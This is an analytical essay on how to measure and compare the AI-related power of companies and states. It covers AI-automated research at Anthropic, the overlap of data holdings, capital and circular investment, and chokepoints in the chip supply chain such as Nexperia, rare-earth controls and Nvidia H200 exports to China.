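If AI can do research, an actor with few researchers may still have large research capacity. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.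 More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

The method gives some reason for caution because Claude models assessed Claude's own contribution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

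Claude's share of the work also overstates how much it speeds the work up. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at its old pace, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the overall gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this problem when Claude began producing so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

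METR made the best outside check. From August to October 2026 it studied Anthropic's information on training and compute, saw test results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use in research and development, and thought that growth in compute did not explain it. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is more than the 1.35 above, which suggests that Claude also speeds up much of the work that people still lead.

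METR's estimate is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Still, the estimate is better evidence than the informal polls in which some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR (2026) had already recommended that Anthropic survey more people and give them more finely graded answer options.

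Anthropic's study of its own workforce suggests that human attention is now the main limit. In March 2026, its AI agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian account of the study, notes that agent hours measure computation and tool use, not useful output. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week.

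The same study found that beginners fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. This is consistent with AI replacing routine work and making experienced judgement more valuable. But the company was also growing fast and reorganising, so the study can't show that AI caused the drop.

Suppose P has 100 researchers and enough chips to run 3,000 agents, while Q has 300 researchers and enough chips for 1,000. If each researcher can supervise ten agents, P can use only 1,000 agents because it has too few researchers, and Q can use only 1,000 because it has too few chips. Together they have 400 researchers and enough chips to use 4,000 agents, twice the total they could use separately.

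If the agents improve so that each researcher can supervise 30, P can use 3,000 agents, Q can still use 1,000, and together they can use 4,000. Research capacity is now additive, but only because it depends on chips alone. A model that gave P separate scores for compute and research capacity would then count the same chips twice.

Chips that run research agents cannot train a model or serve customers at the same time. Anthropic had over 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once in August, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A laboratory short of chips could not run that many agents, even with an equally good model.

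Observers disagree about how far the conversion will go. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, which The Decoder summarises, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans still set the direction. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes some observers who expect full automation of AI research and others who see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The figures from 2026 weaken the second view, at least for Anthropic, but they do not yet show that agents can work without researchers. According to METR, staff still use the models mainly as assistants.

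The shift also makes research capacity harder for rivals to judge. They can look up a laboratory's employees, but they can't see how many agents it runs, how good its unreleased models are, or how much of the agents' output it uses. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic comes from figures the company chose to publish, and other laboratories may publish less.

### Pooling data that overlap

An owner of data, like an owner of model weights, can share a copy and keep the original. The owner can still use secrecy, contracts or copyright to keep others from using the data, but may not be able to undo a copy once someone has made one.

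Summing allies' data overstates their combined holdings when they hold some of the same data. Suppose P and Q each have 60 units of data, and 40 of those units are the same. The sum is 120 units, but it counts the 40 common units twice. The union rule subtracts the overlap once, which gives 60 + 60 − 40 = 80 units.

The difference can reverse the result of a contest. If a third actor, T, has 90 units that neither P nor Q holds, P and Q win by 120 to 90 under addition but lose by 80 to 90 under the union rule. Under that rule, Q also adds only 20 units as an ally to P, even though Q holds 60.

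The majority threshold also fails when holdings overlap. If P and Q are the only two actors, there are 80 different units in total and each actor has 60 of them. Each therefore holds three quarters, so both would win under the rule that more than half wins. The model has to compare each coalition directly with its opponents instead, and here neither would win because they are tied.

Extra data may also be less useful than their quantity suggests. Rewording a fact the data already contain adds little, and bad data can make a model worse. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model whose developers focused on removing duplicates and selecting good material. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and trained on much less text than other leading models. Stanford HAI calls its results comparable on several benchmarks. That seems generous for the one it charts, a mathematics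 competition on which Olmo scored 78 per cent and Grok 4 scored 93. The result is still impressive for the model's size, and it shows that word count is a poor measure of data.

### Public text, user records, expert tasks and industrial data

Data can be scarce because the world is running out of it or because some actors lack data that their rivals have. Only the second kind directly affects the balance of power.

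Public text is becoming scarce in the first sense. Leading researchers have claimed that developers have already exhausted the good human-written text on the web, while Epoch AI projects that this will happen between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. But every large developer can collect roughly the same public text, so pooling it adds almost nothing. Licensing makes some text exclusive. In May 2025, for example, the *New York Times* agreed to let Amazon train on its articles.

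Developers can partly make up for a shortage of data by having AI write training data. According to Stanford HAI, mixing this synthetic data with real data can make early training five to ten times faster, but there is no definitive evidence that it can fully replace real text at that stage. It works better in later training, when a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. An actor with enough compute can therefore produce some of the data it needs, much as it can run agents in place of researchers.

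Only a few companies have abundant user records. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Google and Meta have far larger and more diverse global user bases than their Chinese counterparts. Two companies with many of the same users may hold different information about them, such as searches at one and messages at the other. An alliance could gain from combining such records, though privacy law may forbid it. It is also unclear how much the combined records would improve general capability, as opposed to advertising or products for a particular market.

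Expert-made tasks are scarce because skilled people have to produce them. A doctor might write a difficult diagnosis problem with a worked solution, or a programmer might build a task with tests that check the answer. Abecassis and colleagues call expert-labelled data the most expensive and hardest to get, and say that private companies usually own it. For now, these tasks can give a laboratory a real advantage. But the advantage may not last, because a rival with enough money can commission its own tasks, and followers often pay a fraction of the original price a few months later.

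Military and industrial data are harder to replace, because they record events that outsiders did not see and often cannot repeat. Examples include Ukraine's drone footage from its war with Russia and a manufacturer's records of rare faults in its machines. Different owners' records are likely to overlap little, so pooling them adds nearly all of each owner's data, although incompatible formats may make the pool less useful. Such data also have a narrow range of uses. Footage of drone strikes may determine who has the best targeting system without helping anyone train a better general model.

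In 2026, actors differ most clearly in their access to two kinds of data, expert-made tasks for general capability and military and industrial records for particular uses. New public text has become scarcer, but this affects all actors.

Rivals have little chance of measuring these holdings from outside. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training datasets for several of their largest models, though outsiders can still estimate the compute. A dataset needs no visible building or large electricity supply, and a stolen copy may leave no trace. BCG's country comparison uses the number of mobile-broadband subscriptions and the price of a data plan as proxies, and acknowledges that these omit how freely companies may use data and how easily they can combine different kinds. Such a measure would not count a country's unique archive of factory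 or battlefield records.

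## Capital

Money can buy chips, hire researchers and pay experts to write training tasks, so an actor's capital could stand for all of these inputs. Capital also fits the Niou–Ordeshook assumptions better than any single input does. If the units in the five-actor example are billions of dollars, Z can transfer the 30 to V within a day, and Z loses exactly what V gains. Two allies with $50 billion each have $100 billion together.

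Prices also let modellers combine different resources into a single measure of power without guessing the exchange rate between them. If an AI chip costs $40,000 and a researcher costs $1 million a year, a year of the researcher's work is worth 25 chips.

Money is easier to transfer voluntarily than to take by force. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves, which kept Russia from using the money but did not make it theirs to spend. Capital still passes more of the tests than the other candidates, but that advantage may not hold once someone has to decide which sum of money to count and what it will buy.

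### Spending, revenue and market value

The choice of figure changes the ranking, as recent numbers for some of the main actors show:

| Measure | Largest first |
|---|---|
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | Amazon $220bn, Google $195–205bn, Microsoft $170bn, Meta $135–145bn, SpaceX $88bn |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | Google $128bn, Alibaba $38bn, Tencent $29bn, Anthropic $17bn, OpenAI $10bn |
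| Private investment raised in 2026 | OpenAI $137bn, Anthropic $95bn |
| Market value or latest valuation, November 2026 | Apple $5.1tn, Microsoft $3.8tn, Nvidia $3.6tn, SpaceX $1.95tn, Anthropic $1.75tn, OpenAI $1.25tn |

Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon plans the most capital spending, which is money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia have higher market values than Amazon, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI raised more private money than Anthropic in 2026 but has less revenue and a lower valuation. Alibaba has more revenue than Tencent, but Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter was higher, at 81.4 billion yuan (about $11 billion) compared with Alibaba's 50.5 billion (about $7 billion), according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

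Market value is the worst of these as a stand-in for r, because it is not conserved. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by half a trillion dollars after it published its third-quarter results. No rival gained what Alphabet lost. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and fell below their offer price of $83 within days. On this measure, Anthropic lost at least 14 per cent of its power while keeping the same chips and staff. A high share price helps a company raise money, but Anthropic's sale brought in $81.3 billion, about a twentieth of its market value.

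Revenue can mislead as a measure of capital because it leaves out costs. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Almost two thirds of Google's revenue came from advertising, by the figures in The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, and Google has to keep that business running. Profit can mislead even more. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it reflected the company's rising value rather than weakness. Investors held notes that they could exchange for shares. These notes rise in value with the company, and accounting rules record the rise as a loss, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

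Capital spending tracks AI capacity more closely, but that money is already spent, so Amazon can't give V the dollars it has put into buildings and servers. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* found that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta took in $498 billion from their operations in nine months and put $496.7 billion into capital spending, which left almost nothing over.

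The closest match to r is the money an actor can spend now. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The share sale has since added to that.

### What a dollar buys

Two companies can report the same capital spending and end up with quite different amounts of compute. Amazon plans to spend the most in 2026, although at the end of 2025 it owned fewer AI chips than Google or Microsoft, measured in H100-equivalents. It may partly be catching up, but it also builds warehouses, and by Fitzgerald's figures its cloud business accounted for only about two thirds of its capital spending in the third quarter. At Google, about 65 per cent of spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres, which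 last much longer. Meta will rent data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and has committed to pay for only a fifth of their construction.

The price of compute also depends on how early the buyer commits. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts. It quotes the prospectus, which states that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. The prospectus doesn't give the difference. If short-term compute cost 50% more, the same compute would have cost about $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts.

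The number of chips an actor can buy depends on its rivals' budgets as well as its own, because suppliers can't quickly make more. Suppose three actors have $60 billion, $30 billion and $30 billion to spend on chips, and suppliers have 120 units to sell. If the price settles where the chips just sell out, a unit costs $1 billion and the actors get 60, 30 and 30 units. If the first actor borrows another $60 billion to spend on chips, the price rises to $1.5 billion and they get 80, 20 and 20, so the two smaller actors each get a third fewer chips than before, even though their budgets haven't changed.

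This is less of a problem for a model that only compares shares of the total, because the first actor's share of the money and its share of the chips both rose from a half to two thirds. But instead of simply auctioning their output, real suppliers sign long contracts, favour some customers, and may not be allowed to sell to others at all.

### From a budget to a working data centre

One actor can transfer money to another in a day, but the recipient needs much longer to turn it into working chips. If a rival attacks the recipient next month, none of the money will have become chips. Over a five-year rivalry, most of it can be converted. Money is therefore a better measure of an actor's long-run power than of its chances in a short conflict.

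Even the richest companies have to wait for computing capacity. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. The Business Times reports that shortages of advanced chips and of electricity for data centres have persisted across the industry. An AI server needs memory as well as processors, and one missing part can delay the whole machine. A finished building also needs a grid connection, and the utility may first have to build a power line or substation.

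China's main firms also face refusals, most recently under new American limits on renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, which relays a Reuters report. It is now considering moving up to half its budget for Nvidia chips, rentals and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. But Chinese chip factories are already struggling to meet demand.

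The companies expect this to slow them down. Alibaba's cloud business grew by 53 per cent in its latest quarter, but *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that its chief executive expects growth of perhaps 30 to 45 per cent. It also reports that Alibaba may scale back a plan for 20 gigawatts of capacity until its own chips ship. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president said its next model would take longer to train. Moonshot warned that without overseas computing capacity, the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year. None of these companies had run out of money. Tencent made large upfront payments for computing power in the third quarter, so some of its record spending may have gone to reserve capacity it had not yet received.

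Limited supply can also prevent a coalition from spending its members' combined budget. Suppose three firms have $10 billion each, but the suppliers allowed to sell to them can deliver only $18 billion worth of chips. Any one firm could spend its whole budget if the others bought nothing, but together they can spend only $18 billion of their $30 billion. A model that measures the coalition's power by its combined budget therefore overstates that power by two thirds.

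The Gulf states are in a similar position, because they have a great deal of capital but need American licences for the most advanced chips. They can also invest abroad. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) notes that the Emirati investment company MGX took part in Anthropic's rounds of $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May. This gives the United Arab Emirates a claim on Anthropic's future profits, but not the use of its chips.

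### The same dollar on two balance sheets

Allies' capital also can't simply be added together when they own parts of each other. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced investments of $30 billion from Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon, along with a deal for computing capacity with Nvidia and a partnership with Amazon. Critics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier's money can come back to it as sales.

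Suppose a cloud company has $100 billion in cash, a laboratory has $20 billion, and their common rival has $130 billion. The cloud company pays $30 billion for new shares in the laboratory, and the laboratory spends the $30 billion on the cloud company's computing services. Leaving aside the cost of providing the services, their assets in billions of dollars are:

| | Cloud company's cash | Its shares in the laboratory | Laboratory's cash | Sum |
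|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the investment | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| After the investment | 70 | 30 | 50 | 150 |
| After the laboratory buys computing | 100 | 30 | 20 | 150 |

The two balance sheets now add up to $150 billion, more than the rival's $130 billion, but the allies still have only $120 billion in cash. The same $30 billion also appears as investment in the laboratory and as revenue for the cloud company. If another investor buys a few shares at twice the price, the cloud company can value its stake at $60 billion, and the total rises to $180 billion with hardly any new money.

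Accountants avoid this within a group of companies by cancelling the claims its members hold on each other. A modeller can do the same for a coalition, which here gives the correct $120 billion. But the amount to cancel depends on who is in the coalition, so no fixed list of holdings gives the right total for every alliance. If the cloud company sided with the rival against the laboratory, the modeller would have nothing to cancel, but the company's shares in the laboratory would do little to help it buy chips.

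Amazon's dealings with Anthropic follow this pattern on a larger scale. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. Amazon also has an option to invest another $20 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether or not it uses them. Amazon's shares carry no votes, so it can't direct how Anthropic spends the rest of its money.

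However, the funding is only partly circular. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts Amazon's investment so far at about $18 billion. Even if Amazon provided the full $35 billion on top of that, Anthropic would have to find more than half of the $110 billion elsewhere, and it already has large revenues from customers. The deals also give Anthropic computing capacity sooner than it could otherwise have paid for it.

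AI companies can also borrow from their suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes from the chip designer Broadcom that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9 per cent interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. Anthropic can use the chips now, but it has a growing debt that would not be included in a count of its spending.

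Promised spending can also be counted twice. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Amazon and Google are building some of that capacity with their own capital, so adding Anthropic's commitments to their capital spending double-counts those data centres.

### Reading rivals' accounts

Rivals can estimate the spending of large listed companies quite well. For the first nine months of 2026, Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, while the Turkish count is $496.7 billion. The gap is about 4 per cent, at least partly because Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which spread the cost of equipment over several years.

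The laboratories' figures are less reliable. Auditors check a listed company's annual accounts, but Anthropic's third-quarter figures are unaudited. OpenAI isn't listed, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes its revenue figure to an unnamed person. The article adds that the two laboratories have historically calculated revenue differently. The method can matter for sales through cloud companies, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic lists such fees among its costs, which suggests that its revenue includes the full price. A laboratory that counted only the money it received would report less revenue from the same sales.

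Laboratories also quote a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, gives a run rate of $68 billion. Its actual revenue for the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, based on the quarterly results and the 2025 total in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The run rate is a fair guide to current income if sales hold up, but a rival could easily mistake it for money Anthropic has already received.

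Investments between companies are harder still to value. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. The two sides name each other in only four. Alphabet's filings refer to Anthropic as "a private company", and Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai, to which it has committed about $11.6 billion. An outsider who doesn't know who has paid whom can't cancel out the claims that members of a coalition have on each other.

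Even the two parties to a deal can disagree about its value. At the end of September, Amazon valued its convertible notes in Anthropic at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. The holder and the issuer value such notes by different methods, so some gap is normal, but this one is almost as large as Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

State funds vary widely in what they disclose. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund reported assets of $913 billion for the end of 2024, while the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority publishes its long-term returns but not its total. Even if rivals knew a fund's total accurately, they would have to guess how much of it the government would spend on AI, since these funds also hold property, infrastructure and stakes in ordinary companies that they could not sell quickly without lowering the price.

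## The chip supply chain

Chinese technology companies can afford far more Nvidia chips than they can get, because both Washington and Beijing can stop the sale. Neither budgets nor chip counts measure this power to stop a sale. A company that makes an indispensable part of every AI chip also has it, but may own hardly any AI chips itself. A balance-of-power model could instead measure actors' power by how hard they are to replace.

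Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, gave the best-known account of this kind of power. They distinguish it from market power, which a state has when others want access to its large economy, and from the power a state has over another that can't buy some good elsewhere. They study the networks that carry money, data and goods around the world. Users tend to join the services that others already use, so a few hubs handle most of the traffic. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, served about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016. A bank that loses access has no comparable alternative, because nearly all the other large banks use SWIFT.

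The chokepoint effect, as Farrell and Newman call it, is a state's ability to limit others' access to a hub. To use it, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and laws and agencies through which it can give orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States had authority over the main internet companies but lacked the institutions to make them cut off other states, so it could only collect information from the companies.

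Farrell and Newman studied banking and the internet, and mentioned supply chains mostly in passing. Chip production is concentrated for somewhat different reasons. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and improves with every wafer it processes, so latecomers struggle to catch up. Farrell and Newman also exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers, so an analyst has to check each step of production for a chokepoint.

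### The suppliers of one AI chip

Nvidia designs the H200 but relies on other companies to make it. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software and send the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it.

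TSMC then cuts the wafers into processors and mounts each one beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly. TSMC calls this packaging process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

| Step or material | Leading supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | More than half of the world's AI compute |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | Most of the market together |
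| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All sales |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 50% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC's own process |
| Gallium | China | 99% |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 85% |

Nvidia's share follows from the earlier estimate that its Blackwell chips alone provided about half of the world's compute in mid-2026. TSMC's share is for the second quarter of 2026 and comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. These figures cover sales of all contract-made chips, including cheap ones, so they probably understate how much AI depends on TSMC.

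The memory figure, also for the second quarter, comes from SamMobile (2026), which puts Samsung's share at 33 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining 17 per cent belongs to the American company Micron. Shares in this market can change quickly. Lapedus, in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, reported only 22 per cent for Samsung in the third quarter of 2025. ASML has no competing supplier that could gain share from it in this way.

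China's share of gallium, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025), is the largest for any material here, but it gives China less control over AI chips than one might expect, because the H200's circuits are silicon and gallium goes mainly into power electronics and radio components. Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025) estimates China's share of rare-earth production at about 69 per cent, lower than its share of processing. Rare earths matter for AI chips partly because factory machines use magnets made from them.

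### The minimum rule

If every step is necessary, the scarcest input sets the output. Let each chip need aᵢ units of input i, and let xᵢ be the amount available. The number of chips is then

min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

Suppose Nvidia can get a million processors, packaging for 900,000 chips and 3.6 million memory stacks. If each chip needs six stacks, the memory limits Nvidia to 600,000 chips, and doubling the number of processors would not raise that limit.

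Suppose there are enough processors for 1,000,000 chips but only enough memory for 600,000. A supplier of half the memory could halve output to 300,000 by stopping deliveries. A supplier of half the processors could cut output by only a sixth, to 500,000, even though both suppliers have the same market share.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks TSMC's most advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, three inputs that may limit output. Memory may be the tightest limit for China, since more Chinese processors would not help much without memory to pair with them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory this could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028.

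An input's price is a poor guide to the damage its absence would do. A $5 part accounts for less than 0.02 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip, but if the chip can't work without it, the part's supplier can stop the sale.

Within a single step, suppliers' capacities do add up, so the effect of one supplier stopping depends on its rivals' spare capacity. If a supplier with a fifth of the market stops, buyers lose nothing when the others can raise output by a quarter, but lose a fifth of their supply when the others are already at full capacity. Lapedus reported that makers of high-bandwidth memory were sold out and appeared to be for 2026 as well. Even Micron, the smallest of the three makers, could therefore cause a serious shortage by stopping.

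The minimum rule lets a small holder block alone, which is impossible in the additive model. Suppose D designs chips, F fabricates them and M makes the memory, and their sales are worth 80, 15 and 5 units. If the model adds up sales, D wins alone. If each is the only supplier of its step, nobody gets chips unless all three cooperate, so M can block D and F with 5 per cent of total sales. But M can't win alone, because it can't make chips without them either.

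M's power also depends on actors outside the chain. If a fourth company learns to make the same memory, M can no longer block alone, even with the same factories and staff. A fixed list of holdings can't represent this, because the value of M's entry depends on what everyone else can do.

M would also find it hard to trade this position for safety the way Z did by giving units to V. M could promise to deliver memory to V, but it could later stop deliveries. It could also help V build a memory factory, but that would take years and make M easier to replace.

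### New chips and installed chips

A buyer cut off from new chips can still use the ones it has, so the effect is gradual. In the earlier example, an actor that bought no chips for a year fell from 60 to 23 per cent of the world's compute. That is a large loss of relative power, but the actor has time to respond, and under A6 it could still fight with everything it has.

Governments can sometimes regulate the use of installed chips through the companies that operate them. The United States did this in November 2026, when it issued limits on renting out chips abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs American permission to start offering companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, even if its chips are already installed. The limit is 12 million units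 of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes), equivalent to about 760 H100s.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency behind the rule had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. Even if the rule stands, a foreign operator that violates it would still have working chips, though it would risk penalties and the loss of future supplies.

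A supplier that withholds its product also loses sales and gives customers a reason to find or build an alternative. Farrell and Newman expect established networks to resist change over the short to medium term, but how long that is varies widely by product, as three recent disputes illustrate.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. These chips have little to do with AI, but Nexperia's production was divided between countries in a way that resembles the AI chip supply chain. Its European factories made wafers, and Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of its shipments came from an assembly plant in Dongguan, China.

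The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* describes how the dispute began. In October 2025 the Dutch government announced that it had taken effective control of Nexperia in late September, citing national security. A Dutch court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and within weeks Honda and other carmakers had to halt production of some models. China lifted the ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch government gave up control in November.

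By then the two halves of the company were in conflict. The Chinese unit complained that headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, while headquarters accused the unit of ignoring instructions. Each half could stop the other's usual production, so each began to replace the other.

Wingtech's chairwoman said in January 2026 that the Dutch side was spending about $300 million to have 90 per cent of its capacity outside China by mid-year, according to The Business Times' *Europe and China’s feud over chips is reaching a breaking point*. The Chinese unit looked for other wafers and told Yicai Global in September that it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain. Both claims come from the Chinese side, but they suggest that replacing suppliers of even these simple chips took most of a year.

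The dispute continues. In February 2026 a Dutch court ordered an investigation of Nexperia and upheld its chief executive's suspension. Wang (2026) reported in July, in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, that the two governments had agreed to help the companies settle the matter through talks. But by November Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for building a separate Chinese supply chain, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Nexperia's court-appointed officials were looking for buyers for a stake. Wingtech says the officials have proposed splitting off the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to divide the company.

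The Dutch authorities took control of Nexperia's management but couldn't make the Dongguan plant ship chips, so they fell well short of the complete takeover that A6 assumes.

### Rare earths and gallium

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. In May, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets.

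China went further on 9 October with a rule that foreign manufacturers would need Beijing's permission to export products from their own countries if these contained more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth materials (Antena 3, *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, 2025). Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025).

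Both governments backed down within a month. China suspended the October rules for a year, and Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that the United States agreed to delay a rule extending its export restrictions to companies half owned by firms on its blacklist. According to Antena 3, China's rare-earth exports rose 75 per cent between September and October, after falling for three months.

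China thus won a concession before its 0.1 per cent rule had taken effect. The threat of the rule might not have worked alone, because China had already shown the damage it could do with its April licences, which remained in force.

China similarly banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after Washington tightened its restrictions on chip technology, and suspended the ban in November 2025. Tom's Hardware reported at the time of the suspension that no Western alternative was expected to reach a large scale within 12 months. Gallium prices had risen sharply after earlier controls in 2023, but global output of AI chips grew rapidly throughout.

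Both suspensions are temporary. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause on the October rules now runs to 10 January 2027. The pause on the gallium ban runs to 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), but exporters still need licences and can't sell to American military users. These short extensions let China keep the threat of restrictions without suffering the consequences of imposing them, although they also give buyers time to build up stocks.

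### Nvidia's chips for China

Either the United States or China can block a sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and both have done so. Washington barred these sales until December 2025, when Trump announced that he would allow them for approved customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, and the exports could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. The chips also had to pass independent tests in the United States.

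In July, an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, despite export approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, Beijing allowed in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

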